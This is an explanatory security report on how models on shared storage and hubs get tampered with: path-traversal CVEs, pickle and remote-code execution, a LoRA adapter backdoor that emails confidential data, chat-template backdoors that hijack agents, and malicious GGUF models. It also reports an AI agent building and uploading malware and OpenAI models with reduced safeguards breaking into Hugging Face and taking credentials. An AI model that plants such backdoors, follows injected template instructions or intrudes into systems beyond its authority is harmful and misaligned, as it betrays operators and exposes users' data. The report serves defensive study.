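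**Holders of storage credentials** that permit writing to a bucket can replace a model from any computer that can reach the bucket, without access to the cluster. When Dynamo streams models from a bucket, the storage software in each worker pod uses the credentials directly. NVIDIA lists several kinds, including managed identities and an Azure account key, which normally gives full access to the storage account. The workers only need to read, but with such a key, an attacker who controls one worker can change the model for every server that streams it. Intel warns that mounting a personal Hugging Face cache into a container also exposes the user's login token.

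**Backup and copy tools** need broad write access to restore files. An attacker who alters a backup doesn't have to touch the live directory, because a later restore will copy the altered model into it. This could happen weeks after the operator has cleaned up the original attack. Copy tools can also have flaws that let the source of a copy write files outside the destination the user chose.

### Flaws that let outsiders write

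In September 2023 a researcher known as l1k3beef reported that Triton's load command accepted file names that led out of the model directory. Protect AI, a security company, got the attack to work and found that it could overwrite any file on the server, including those of running models. The attack required explicit mode, which isn't the default. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 2.40. *CVE-2023-31036* (CVE Program, 2024), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, lists all earlier versions as affected. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no known exploitation when it assessed the flaw in January 2024.

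Protect AI found that an attacker can run code on the server without this flaw. In explicit mode, the load command can include a model's files in the request, and the model can be written in Python, so anyone who can send the command can run code. The fix for the flaw didn't change this, because NVIDIA designed the command to work that way.

NVIDIA disclosed two more path flaws in Triton in August 2026. One is in the plugin for MLflow, a system for managing models. According to CVE Program's *CVE-2026-47487* (2026), a user could read or modify files outside the model directory by putting a path in a model's name. The other, described in CVE Program's *CVE-2026-47630* (2026), might let an attacker run code. Both require local access, and CISA recorded no known exploitation of either. NVIDIA's severity scores, 4.4 and 5.5 out of 10, may understate the risk of tampering. NVIDIA rated the effect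 on integrity (whether an attacker can change data) as "none" for both, although the first entry describes a user modifying files.

Ollama, a popular program for running models, had a flaw in how it downloaded them. Each model in an Ollama registry comes with a list of its files and their digests, and Ollama used each digest in the name of the stored file. *Probllama*, by the cloud security company Wiz, explains that the program didn't check that the digest was really a digest. A malicious registry could send a file path instead, and Ollama would write the file there. Wiz's researchers used this to register a new model on the server and then run code.

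Attackers had to be able to send requests to Ollama. A default Linux installation accepted them only from the same machine, but the Docker version accepted them from the network and ran as root. Wiz found more than 1,000 Ollama servers exposed to the internet but doesn't say what share of them had the flaw. Ollama's developers committed a fix about four hours after Wiz's report and released it three days later, in version 0.1.34. OSV's *CVE-2024-37032* (2024) lists every earlier version as affected.

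When a user copies files out of a container with Docker's copy command, Docker packs them into an archive and a program on the user's machine unpacks it. Imperva's *CopyEscape* describes a flaw in this process. A malicious container could replace a folder with a link while Docker was packing it. The unpacking program would then follow the link and write a file outside the chosen destination, with the permissions of the person running the command. In Imperva's Linux test, a copy made as root replaced a system program, which later ran the researchers' code as root.

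When an engineer copies a newly trained model out of a training container that an attacker controls, the copy could overwrite any production model on the destination machine that the engineer's account can change. CVE Program's *CVE-2026-17106* (2026) links to public exploit code. Docker fixed the copy command in Engine 29.7.0, but that release broke some ordinary functions, so Imperva recommends 29.7.2 or later. Docker fixed its desktop product on August 10, 2026.

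Docker had two related flaws in the step that prepares a container's volumes for a copy. OSV's *CVE-2026-42306* (2026) describes how a malicious container could redirect a mount to a folder on the host and possibly overwrite files there. The flaw in OSV's *CVE-2026-41568* let a container create only empty files and folders, and it required a mounted volume, which many model servers have. Docker's developers have patched both flaws.

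Kubernetes' copy command, kubectl cp, had similar problems years earlier. It runs an archiving program inside the container and unpacks the result on the user's machine. A malicious container could supply its own version of that program and write files anywhere the user could, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2019-11249*. A second flaw, described in OSV's *CVE-2019-11251* (2020), let a container use two links to write outside the destination folder. Kubernetes' developers fixed it in slightly later versions.

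| Flaw | What the attacker needed | Affected versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triton load command (CVE-2023-31036) | Access to the load command in explicit mode | Before 2.40 |
| Triton MLflow plugin (CVE-2026-47487) | Local access | Up to 26.02 |
| Triton path flaw (CVE-2026-47630) | Local access | Up to 26.05 |
| Ollama download (CVE-2024-37032) | Access to Ollama's network interface | Before 0.1.34 |
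| Docker copy, unpacking (CVE-2026-17106) | Control of a container that a user copies from | Engine and command-line program before 29.7.0, Desktop before 4.86.0, Compose before 5.4.0, Sandboxes before 0.38.0 |
| Docker copy, volume setup (CVE-2026-42306) | Control of a container during a copy | Engine before 29.5.1 |
| kubectl cp (CVE-2019-11249) | Control of a container that a user copies from | Before 1.13.9, 1.14.5 and 1.15.2 |
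| kubectl cp (CVE-2019-11251) | Control of a container that a user copies from | Before 1.13.11, 1.14.7 and 1.15.4 |

An outsider may be able to change a model that vLLM has loaded into memory without changing the files in the model directory. The server's optional API key protects only web addresses that begin with certain prefixes, and the address for updating a model's weights doesn't. vLLM's developers therefore warn that anyone who can reach the server over the network may be able to use that address.

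### The SAP and Azure cases

The closest public example of a shared-storage failure at an AI provider comes from SAP AI Core, a cloud service for training and running models. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes how researchers started with an ordinary customer's access, which includes running code in a pod. SAP didn't let the pod run as root, but it let the pod use the user ID of the cluster's traffic filter, which was exempt from the filter's rules. With that ID, the researchers could reach SAP's internal network.

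Researchers found six network file systems at SAP that required no credentials. Anyone who could connect could view and edit the files, which included code and training datasets in folders for different customers. Pod settings such as access modes and read-only mounts would not have prevented this, because the researchers connected to the storage directly. They also found an unprotected deployment service, which gave them keys to SAP's image registry and then administrator rights over the cluster.

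Wiz installed its own software package on the cluster to get those rights, but it doesn't report altering any customer's files, images or models. It says an attacker could have poisoned images and manipulated model answers. It doesn't mention model weights among the files on the six shares. According to Wiz, no customer data was compromised. SAP released a first fix in February 2024. The researchers got around it that month with two new flaws, and SAP had fixed all the flaws by May 15.

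Orca Security researchers altered scripts, rather than model files, in their own test workspace on Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's service for building and running models. A linked storage account held the scripts that start each step of a job. The researchers created a user whose only rights were to read and write that account. This user replaced a script, and the next scheduled job ran the replacement and printed a secret from the workspace's key store.

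The replaced script also ran with the permissions of the machine that executed it. By default, that machine could act as the person who had created it, in this case the owner of the whole Azure subscription. Orca used this to make its storage-only user an owner too. Microsoft said the behaviour was intended but later changed the service to run jobs from a saved snapshot of the code, so editing a script in storage no longer affects existing or scheduled jobs.

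Notebooks were open to a similar attack. NetSPI's *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)* shows that anyone with read and write access to the storage account could add code to a colleague's notebook, regardless of their permissions in the machine-learning service. The code ran the next time the colleague or a scheduled job ran the notebook. NetSPI also found that users with the Reader role, which is meant to be read-only, could get the storage account's keys and so gain write access. Microsoft promptly fixed the problem with the Reader role.

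Wiz, Orca Security and NetSPI describe research, and neither they nor the vulnerability records above document a criminal attack through a shared model volume. This is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because the servers covered here don't routinely record which file contents they loaded, and temporary volumes are deleted with their pods.

### A vulnerability or documented behaviour?

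Microsoft replied to Orca that access to the storage account is equivalent to access to the machine that runs the jobs. On this view, a user who replaces a script gains no new access. Microsoft had taken a similar position in 2023 on Azure Functions, its service for running small programs, after another report from Orca. In *Best practices regarding Azure storage keys* (2023), Microsoft wrote that the case was not a security issue, although customers who grant overly broad permissions put other resources at risk.

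Makers of serving systems have another reason for this view. Triton can run models written in Python because users want to supply their own code, and a server can't distinguish a colleague's code from an intruder's if both arrive in the same folder. Protect AI, which published an attack tool for Triton, agrees that the attack method that still works uses a feature, not a vulnerability.

Orca Security objects that its test user gained far more than control of the machine-learning service. The attack worked in a default, supported configuration and reached a key store outside the workspace, then the whole subscription. Microsoft's rule can be read broadly enough to cover this, since anyone with access to the machine could use the same identities. But an administrator would then have to know that permission to edit stored files can carry the rights of whoever created the machine. Microsoft updated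 its documentation to explain the rule only after Orca's report. Infosecurity Magazine's *Privilege Escalation Flaw Found in Azure Machine Learning Service* presents the finding as a critical vulnerability, contrary to Microsoft's view.

Microsoft fixed the flaw that gave Readers write access, and NVIDIA fixed the one that let a load command write outside the model directory. Both companies treat what an authorised writer can do as the operator's responsibility. That is defensible if the operator knows who the writers are, but group settings, shared folders and storage keys make it hard to list them all.

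Operators can overlook a risk that is labelled as documented behaviour, because it usually gets no CVE number or patch. A tool that looks for outdated software will find nothing wrong with a fully updated Triton server, even if every notebook in the company can write to its model directory.

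## How can loading a model file run an attacker's code?

Some model files contain instructions that the loading program carries out. The best-known example is the pickle format. Other model files contain the name of a function or Python file, which the program looks up and runs. An attacker who can alter either kind of file can therefore run code inside the server, usually while the model is loading, before any user has sent a request.

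### How pickle works

A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small virtual machine that comes with Python. Each instruction adds a value to a stack, or pile, of values or acts on the values at the top. To save a list of three numbers, Python writes instructions that push the numbers onto the stack and gather them into a list. To load the file, Python follows the instructions in order and returns the value that remains at the end.

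Two of these instructions make the format dangerous. GLOBAL looks up a function by name and puts it on the stack, and REDUCE calls it. The file below uses them to call len, a harmless Python function that counts the characters in a piece of text.

| Instruction | What the loader does | Stack afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLOBAL | Finds the function len and pushes it | len |
| BINUNICODE | Pushes the text "model" | len, "model" |
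| TUPLE1 | Wraps the text in a list of arguments | len, ("model") |
| REDUCE | Calls len with those arguments and pushes the result | 5 |
| STOP | Returns the top value | empty |

A program that opens this file to get weights receives the number 5. It can reject the number, but the call has already happened. An attacker would replace len with a function that runs system commands. The rest of the file could hold the original instructions, so the model loads and works normally.

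Python can't drop the two instructions, because ordinary files need them. For example, PyTorch, a popular library for building and running models, calls a function to rebuild each block of numbers. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, a PyTorch file is a ZIP archive that stores the numbers in separate entries, alongside a pickle file called data.pkl that describes how to put them together. An attacker can edit data.pkl without changing any of the weights.

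### PyTorch's weights-only loading

PyTorch has a restricted pickle reader, which a program selects with the setting weights_only. Since version 2.6 PyTorch has used it by default, unless the program supplies its own pickle module. The ordinary reader can import any function from any installed Python module, but the restricted one doesn't import anything. When it reaches GLOBAL, it looks up the requested name in a fixed list. According to comments in PyTorch's source code, the list contains PyTorch's own data types, the functions that rebuild blocks of numbers and a few simple containers. The function len isn't on the list, so the load would stop with an error at the first row of the table.

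Operators sometimes remove this protection themselves. The error message includes instructions for turning the restriction off or adding the missing function to the list, with a warning to do so only if the file's source is trusted. For old files that contain a whole model object and not just its weights, PyTorch's documentation recommends turning the restriction off. The environment variable TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD also turns it off wherever a program doesn't specify a setting. Someone who sets this variable to get one old model running also exposes the server to every other pickle file it loads that way. A second variable, TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD, imposes the restriction even where a program's code turns it off.

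The restricted reader has had serious flaws. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) describes one in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier that let an attacker run code even with the setting on. The person who reported it noted in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* that PyTorch's documentation had called this mode safe. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw.

In January 2026, OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) disclosed another flaw that let a crafted file corrupt the server's memory. The code that reads the file applied an instruction meant for dictionaries to other kinds of object, and didn't check the declared size of a block of numbers against the data in the archive. An attacker might have been able to use this corruption to run code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026) lists 2.10.0 as the first fixed version, so an operator who upgraded to 2.6 for the safer default is still vulnerable.

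Memory errors are hard to rule out in any program that reads complicated files. PyTorch's developers say they try to prevent them during weights-only loading, but that they may still occur. A file can also load without error and cause one later. For example, a sparse matrix comes with a list of positions, and a program that uses those positions without checking them may read or write outside the matrix's memory. The developers don't claim to protect against files that crash the server or exhaust its memory.

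### Routes that don't need pickle

Replacing pickle with another weight format blocks only some of the ways that loading a model can run an attacker's code. In most of the others, the attacker alters a small file stored next to the weights.

| Route | File the attacker alters | Setting the server needs | Fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrestricted pickle | Any pickle file, including the one inside a PyTorch archive | Weights-only loading off | Weights-only loading, the default since PyTorch 2.6 |
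| Memory error in the restricted reader | A PyTorch archive | None | PyTorch 2.10.0 |
| Model written as code | model.py, for Triton | The Python backend installed | None, because this is intended |
| Python file that the configuration points to | config.json and a Python file, or only the Python file if the model already has one | trust_remote_code on | None, because this is intended |
| Function names in metadata | model_config.yaml, config.json or the metadata of a safetensors file | None | NeMo 2.3.2, and versions of Uni2TS and FlexTok from mid-2025 |
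| Chat template | The template, which may be inside a GGUF file | A server that renders templates without a sandbox | Sandboxed rendering |
| Diffusers flaws | A Python file, and in some variants the configuration | None | Diffusers 0.38.0 |

For Triton's Python backend, a model is a Python program. Its version folder contains a file called model.py, which Triton runs when it loads the model. Models in other formats are also exposed, because the settings file config.pbtxt sets which backend runs a model. An attacker who can write to the model's folder can switch it to the Python backend and add a model.py. An operator who serves only other formats can leave the Python backend out of the image.

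*When Secure Isn't* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) gives two more examples of models that are code by design. TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores a graph of operations, and TensorFlow's developers describe it as insecure for untrusted models. PyTorch Hub, a tool for loading models from GitHub, downloads a repository and runs the Python code in it. A software update won't remove these risks because both tools are working as intended.

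Transformers, Hugging Face's library for text models, can load models whose designs aren't built into the library. For these models, the auto_map entry in config.json gives the Python file and class to use. Transformers runs that file only if the user has turned on trust_remote_code, which many operators have to do because their model won't load otherwise.

Turning on trust_remote_code for a model on a shared volume is risky because it allows any version of the model's code to run. Suppose an engineer reads a model's Python files in March, finds nothing wrong and starts the server with the setting on. If somebody alters one of the files in June, the server runs the altered code the next time it starts, even though the engineer approved only the March version.

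CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Note VU#456290* (2026) explains that even with the setting off, Transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 download a model's custom text-generation code into the local cache before asking for consent. They don't run the code without consent, so this is a much smaller problem than the others. But if the cache is on a shared volume, a copy of an attacker's code stays there even when the user refuses it.

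Developers write chat templates in a language called Jinja. The server runs the template when it formats a conversation, so an attack through this route may begin only with the first chat request. Transformers renders templates in a sandbox, which blocks access to the rest of Python. Plain Jinja has no such barrier, and a template can use it to reach functions that run system commands. CVE-2026-5760 is a flaw of this kind in SGLang. A GGUF file includes the template, so avoiding pickle doesn't protect a server that renders templates this way. (A template can also change a model's answers from inside a sandbox, which is a separate problem.)

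### Function names in metadata

In January 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described the same mistake in the libraries NeMo (NVIDIA), Uni2TS (Salesforce) and FlexTok (Apple and the Swiss university EPFL). All three store part of a model's structure as text and use Hydra, a configuration library maintained by Meta, to rebuild it. The text contains the name of a class and the values to create it with. Hydra's function for this also accepts the name of any Python function. An attacker could therefore replace the class name with the name of a function that runs code, and Hydra would call it.

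The file an attacker alters depends on the library. NeMo reads model_config.yaml from inside the model archive. Uni2TS reads a config.json that comes with the weights. FlexTok reads either a config.json or the short metadata section that a safetensors file can store alongside the weights.

Uni2TS and FlexTok work only with safetensors, a format designed as a safe replacement for pickle. Safetensors stored the metadata as text and ran nothing, as designed, but FlexTok then passed that text to a function that can call other functions. Allowing only safetensors files therefore protects an operator from pickle, but not from unsafe code in the library that reads them.

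NVIDIA's fix for NeMo is sound. It compares each name with a list of permitted packages, imports the object and then checks what it actually imported. The final check is needed because Python code can often reach one function under several names. Hydra's developers added a list of forbidden names, but Unit 42 found it easy to get around, and no released version included it as of January 2026. Hydra's documentation warns against relying on the list alone.

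Unit 42 had found no attacks that used these flaws as of December 2025. The flaw in NeMo had existed since at least 2020, and more than 700 models on Hugging Face use NeMo's format. Unit 42 also counted over a hundred Python libraries that models on Hugging Face depend on, and almost 50 of them use Hydra in some way. That doesn't mean that 50 libraries are vulnerable, because Hydra is safe if an attacker can't control the names it receives. (Palo Alto Networks sells a scanner for such files, so it has an interest in the problem looking large.)

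### The 2025 study of model sharing

Digregorio and colleagues tested whether formats advertised as secure were secure. They first compared how five machine-learning libraries and five model hubs handle shared files. They then searched by hand through the source code of two tools claimed to restore a complete model safely. These were Keras, a neural-network library with a "safe mode", and Skops, which saves models made with the library scikit-learn. Both store a model's structure in JSON, a plain text format.

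They found six unknown flaws, three in each tool, and each let a model file run code while loading:

- Keras accepted an ordinary Python function where it expected a layer of the network, and called it. Version 3.9 limited names to a list of trusted modules.
- Keras's own functions could get around that list. In the demonstration, the model file turned safe mode off during loading. Keras's developers blocked those functions and tightened the check.
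- Keras silently ignored safe mode for models in its older HDF5 format, until version 3.11.3.
- Skops twice validated one name and used another, so a user could approve a harmless type and get a dangerous function. Version 0.12.0 fixed both flaws.
- Skops's tool for writing a model's documentation switched without warning to a loader based on pickle if the file wasn't a ZIP archive. Since version 0.13.0 users have had to allow this explicitly.

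Several weeks after the flaws became public, the researchers uploaded a demonstration file for each one to Hugging Face, with the company's permission. The site labelled three of the files "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and never finished checking the sixth.

The researchers also surveyed 62 people and analysed the answers of the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Of these, 44 worried that a Keras script with safe mode off might run an attacker's code. With safe mode on, only 8 did, and average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10. For PyTorch's weights-only setting, the number who worried fell from 28 to 13. The researchers found participants through social media and personal contacts and call the results indicative. Still, the drop from 44 to 8 is large, and the researchers had already defeated safe mode three times. Google's security team told them that it wouldn't treat safe mode as a security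 boundary and that "models are code".

That goes a little too far as a general rule. A model file is much harder to abuse if the program takes only numbers from it, not function names, and the flaws in Keras and Skops all come from restoring more than numbers. But if the file leaves out everything else, the user has to get the code for the model's structure from somewhere else, and an attacker may be able to alter that too.

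Fixes also reach users slowly. After the release of Keras 3.9.0, 2.x versions from 2023 still had far more downloads than most 3.x releases. A server in a container keeps the library versions in its image until someone rebuilds that image, so a shared volume can deliver a new model to a server whose loader is years old.

### The Diffusers flaws

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, with about seven million downloads a month. Like Transformers, it can run Python files that come with a model, and it has a trust_remote_code setting that is meant to block this unless the user consents. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes several ways around that setting. Zaban and Shani, who work for the security company Zafran, reported two of the flaws, and a GitHub user called Vancir reported three more variants.

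Diffusers loaded a model in two stages. First, the `download` function fetched the files from Hugging Face and stopped if it found custom code that the user hadn't agreed to run. Then `from_pretrained` reread the configuration from disk, searched for custom code by its own rules and ran what it found. Only `download` checked for consent, so an attacker's code would run without it if `download` missed the code and `from_pretrained` found it.

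| Variant | What the attacker supplied | Why the check failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None.py (CVE-2026-44827) | A file with that name in the model's repository | The check didn't recognise the file as custom code |
| Race (CVE-2026-45804) | A configuration changed during the download | The check saw the earlier configuration |
| Second repository (CVE-2026-44513) | Custom code in a repository that the user named separately | The check looked only at the first repository's files |
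| Local model, remote code (CVE-2026-44513) | The same | The check never ran |
| Local model with its own code (CVE-2026-44513) | A Python file in the model's folder, with a reference to it in the configuration | The check never ran |

The first variant came from a programming error. If the user didn't ask for custom code, the variable for its name contained Python's empty value, None. The loader added ".py" to it and searched for a file called None.py. An attacker who put such a file in the repository didn't have to change the configuration. The file could also contain a working version of the normal model code, so the user got the expected images.

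The race is an example of a check-to-use gap, the time between checking a file and loading it. Diffusers requested the configuration first and the other files separately, and by default each request fetched the newest version. In Zaban and Shani's tests, an attacker had about 0.3 seconds between the two requests to publish a changed configuration. The attack could work against a popular model, though nobody could time it to a chosen victim's download. If 10,000 people a day download the model for the first time, spread evenly over the day, on average 0.035 of them are between the two requests at any moment (10,000 × 0.3 / 86,400). An attacker who published the change once an hour and quickly reverted it would catch about one person every 29 hours.

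Zaban and Shani class all the variants as check-to-use flaws, but only the race depends on timing. In the other four, the check would have failed even if the files had not changed for months. OSV's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026) describes the cause more precisely, explaining that the check was inside the download function instead of at the point where Diffusers loads the code. Hugging Face moved the check to that point in version 0.38.0, released on April 30, 2026, six weeks after Zafran's report.

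According to The Hacker News, Diffusers' maintainers advised people who couldn't upgrade immediately to search their local model folders for unexpected Python files. They also advised users to read a second repository's code before naming it in a load command.

Zaban and Shani found a related flaw in Transformers. Transformers normally records which version of the configuration it read and fetches the other files from that same version. Some parts of the program didn't pass the version on when they fetched the Python file, so Transformers could load a newer file instead. The attack works only if the user has turned on trust_remote_code. Transformers prints a warning but still runs the code. Hugging Face has acknowledged the flaw.

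### Why "local" doesn't mean "trusted"

The last variant in the table matters most for shared volumes. When a user gave Diffusers the path of a local folder, Diffusers had nothing to download, so it never ran the function that contained the check. Any Python file that the folder's configuration referred to ran without the user's consent.

Servers that read a shared volume load models this way. A job fetches the files, and the server then opens the folder. If the job uses an ordinary download tool, it copies any Python files without requiring consent to run them. A server with an older version of Diffusers treated the folder as local and didn't require consent either, even if the model had come from a stranger's Hugging Face page an hour earlier. A None.py file planted in the folder should also have worked, because the loader searched local folders by the same rules.

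A local path shows where a file is now, but not where it came from or who has edited it since. The assumption behind the old design, that local files can be trusted, is reasonable on a laptop, where the person who loads a model usually chose and downloaded it. On a volume that notebooks, training jobs and backup tools can all write to, a remote file might well be safer, since a download pinned to a commit at least gets a fixed version.

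Diffusers 0.38.0 extends the consent requirement to the local case. But as with Transformers, an operator who has turned on trust_remote_code is not protected if somebody later edits the model's code.

### An AI agent that published malicious models

On November 24, 2026, the security company JFrog reported malicious models on Hugging Face that combined several of these routes. It concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested them. The agent was ARTEX, an automated attack system running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person who directed it.

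According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the first model was presented as a tuned version of Llama 3.2. Its auto_map entry pointed to the attacker's Python files, two pickle files carried the same code, and its chat template was written to escape Jinja's sandbox. A cautious configuration would have stopped all three. Transformers doesn't run the Python files without trust_remote_code, PyTorch 2.6 and later block the pickles by default, and Transformers' sandbox blocks the template.

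The code ran on the machine that uploaded it fourteen seconds after the upload. It collected that machine's secrets, including the agent's OpenAI key and a database password, and published them on Hugging Face. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model that contained only code and no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

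The code sent what it stole to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, using an access token in the model's files. A company that lets its servers contact only approved sites would probably have approved Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup suggests letting servers download from the site but blocking uploads.

The second model searched for folders of stored models, the Hugging Face cache and the settings of databases and messaging systems, which shows that the attacker was targeting model servers in particular. ThreatRoundup suggests that this pattern fits one specific serving platform. This was a single failed campaign, so it doesn't show how common such attacks are.

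### What the attacker gains

Code that runs during loading has the same access as the server process, so it can usually read the other models on the volume and sometimes customers' requests in log files. It can also read the process's environment variables, where operators often put database passwords and keys for storage buckets. In Kubernetes, a pod may hold a token that lets it send commands to the cluster. The code in the ARTEX models collected environment variables and any such token, along with details of the machine's network routes, mounted volumes and GPUs.

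A model server's network access may be worth more to an attacker than its files, because the server can often reach internal databases and storage that an outsider can't. In July 2026 an intruder got into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset, which ran code on a machine that processed uploads. Zaban and Shani recount that the intruder then took over the node, collected cloud and cluster credentials and entered several internal clusters. OpenAI later said that the intruder was a group of its own models, whose safeguards it had deliberately reduced for an evaluation. The intrusion produced more than 17,000 logged events in one weekend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had altered public models or container images. Although this intruder used a dataset, a model file that runs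 code would put an attacker in the same position on a company's own cluster.

A writable shared volume also lets an attack spread between servers. Suppose an attacker can write only to a folder that holds a small test model. When server A loads the tampered model, it runs the attacker's code. Server A can write to the whole volume, so the code can alter the production models that servers B and C load, or the compile cache they share. The code can also restore the original test model, which leaves nothing suspicious in the folder where the attack began.

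## What harm can a tampered model do without running code?

A tampered model can do harm even if none of its files contains a program. It can give wrong answers, write insecure code, or send data to an attacker through tools its operator has connected, such as email. An attacker can cause this by changing the base weights, adding an adapter, or editing the chat template, tokenizer or configuration. Most of the research concerns backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when a chosen trigger appears in its input. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes backdoors from malware in model files, because a backdoored model has learned a conditional instruction and the server executes no malicious code.

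### What safetensors guarantees

Reading a safetensors file doesn't execute code because the file holds only numbers and a description of their layout. Düzgün (2026) writes in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the loader also rejects a file with extra bytes after the last block of weights, so an attacker can't append a program.

The format doesn't guarantee that the weights are the ones the publisher released. If somebody retrains a model and saves it with the same layout, the new file is valid and is the same size as the original.

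Safetensors doesn't protect neighbouring files such as the tokenizer either. The tokenizer contains a list that matches pieces of text to numbers. If an attacker swaps the entries for "approve" and "reject", a model that reviews loan applications still chooses the number it learned for "approve", but the server prints "reject".

### Why a small adapter can change a large model

A LoRA adapter leaves the base weights alone and adds the product of two narrow matrices to them:

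W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here W is one of the base model's weight matrices, with *d* rows and *k* columns. B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *k* columns. The rank *r* is small, and α is a scaling number in the adapter's configuration file.

With *r* = 1, B could be a column of the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and A a row of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Their product has nine entries, from 0.1 to 0.9, so six stored numbers change all nine entries of a 3 × 3 matrix. The saving is greater for larger matrices. A rank-16 adapter for two matrices in each layer of Llama-2-7B needs 0.12% as many numbers as the base model, yet it can change every entry in those matrices.

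An attacker can also change an adapter's effect without touching its weights, because doubling α in the configuration file doubles the whole update. Or they can add the update to the base weights in advance and save the result, W′, as ordinary base weights. The saved model has the same size and layout as the original, and there is no adapter file for an operator to notice.

### An adapter that emails confidential data

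Kaplan (2026), in *The Mole in the Model*, built a small adapter of this kind for the security company Origin (originsec on GitHub). The adapter turns Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, into a drug laboratory's assistant that secretly emails confidential research to an outside address. Red Hat reproduced the test in September 2026. The adapter has rank 16 and 8.8 million parameters, 1.75% of the model's total, and takes up 35 MB. Training it took about six minutes on one consumer graphics card.

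The training set had 270 examples, according to Red Hat (Kaplan gives about 200). In 130 of them, the user mentions confidential drug data, and the assistant emails it out before answering. The other 140 show normal behaviour, including 45 legitimate emails to colleagues, which trains the model to leak data only when that topic comes up. The trigger is ordinary laboratory language, such as compound codes and the word "confidential", so the attacker doesn't have to send anything.

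Red Hat tried two trigger prompts and two control prompts. With the adapter, the model sent the data out on both triggers and neither control. The base model sent nothing on any of the four. In one published transcript, the user asks for help with a report section on a compound's stability. The model sends the compound's name and measurements through a stand-in email tool that only writes to a file, then replies with a three-point summary that doesn't mention the email. The base model offered a template for the section, which was closer to what the user wanted, so an attentive user might have noticed that the adapted model's answer was worse.

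Four prompts give very little evidence about reliability. An adapter that worked on half of all trigger prompts would succeed on both of the two tested a quarter of the time. One that leaked data on half of all harmless prompts would pass both controls just as often. The test also used one very small model, which Kaplan calls "deliberately weak", and made-up data in the style of the training examples. The test does show that the attack takes few resources to build.

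Red Hat loaded the adapter into a running vLLM server by sending a web request to `/v1/load_lora_adapter` with a name for the adapter and its path on disk. vLLM then listed the adapter as a second model beside the base model. The test program sent its prompts to the new name, and another request unloaded the adapter. The endpoint works only if the operator has enabled runtime adapter loading.

vLLM applies a loaded adapter only to requests that name it, and everyone else still gets the clean model, so Red Hat overstates the result when it concludes that any attacker who can reach this endpoint gains full control. To affect other users, an attacker would have to take over a name those users already request, for example by unloading an approved adapter and loading an altered one under the same name. Red Hat is right that this would leave few traces, because the server doesn't restart and its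 log shows only an ordinary successful request.

### Backdoors in chat templates

An attacker can change a model's behaviour through its chat template without any training. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to the templates of GGUF models. If the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase, the new lines put the attacker's instructions at the start of the prompt, ahead of the operator's. Otherwise the model receives the same text as before. This is normal template logic, so the sandbox that stops templates from running system commands doesn't prevent it.

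The researchers tested eighteen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In one experiment, the trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instructions told the model to make subtle errors. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% with the trigger and stayed within about two percentage points of normal without it. The errors were plausible. For example, one model said Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest. In another experiment, the models included the attacker's web address in about 90% of triggered answers and in none of the others. Results differed little between llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang because all four run the template that comes with the model.

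Fogel and colleagues also tested agents, which are models that can use tools. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the hidden instructions hijacked 61% of tasks with Mistral-8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B often ran out of space for its reasoning or considered only the user's request, so the researchers don't attribute its lower rate to better safety. In a separate demonstration, a shopping agent sent the customer's card details to the attacker in all four triggered trials and then completed the purchase normally.

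Most of the defences tested had little effect, because they deal with hostile text in emails, web pages and tool descriptions, and the template adds its instructions elsewhere. One defence reduced the attack's success rate for Mistral-8B on a second benchmark from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

Tampered templates are still much easier to find than altered weights, because a person can read a template. In April 2026 Hugging Face had 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct templates, few enough to review by hand. Pillar Security (2025), where Fogel works, warned Hugging Face and the makers of LM Studio, a program for running models, about the problem in June 2025. Neither classed it as a vulnerability in its own product, which left users to check the models.

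### Malicious templates on Hugging Face

On November 26, 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for the security site malspark. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. By the next day, the models had 2,428 downloads.

An account called Mir2k had published two of the five, which made up 1,946 of the downloads. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes how the attack developed:

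1. Mir2k created its repositories on November 22 and uploaded two working models with clean templates. Each file had a Windows program attached after the last block of weights. GGUF loaders ignore anything there, so the program did nothing.
2. On November 26 Mir2k replaced the templates. The new ones told the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language.
3. If a user pasted that line into PowerShell, it cut the program out of the model file on disk and started it. The program could then steal passwords, record keystrokes and give the attacker remote control.

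Either model would have answered normally if tested on November 25, and its template contained nothing suspicious. The only warning sign was the extra data at the end of the file. A GGUF file includes its template, so people who already had a model kept the clean template until they downloaded the file again. A scheduled job that fetches the newest version would have replaced a dormant file with an active one.

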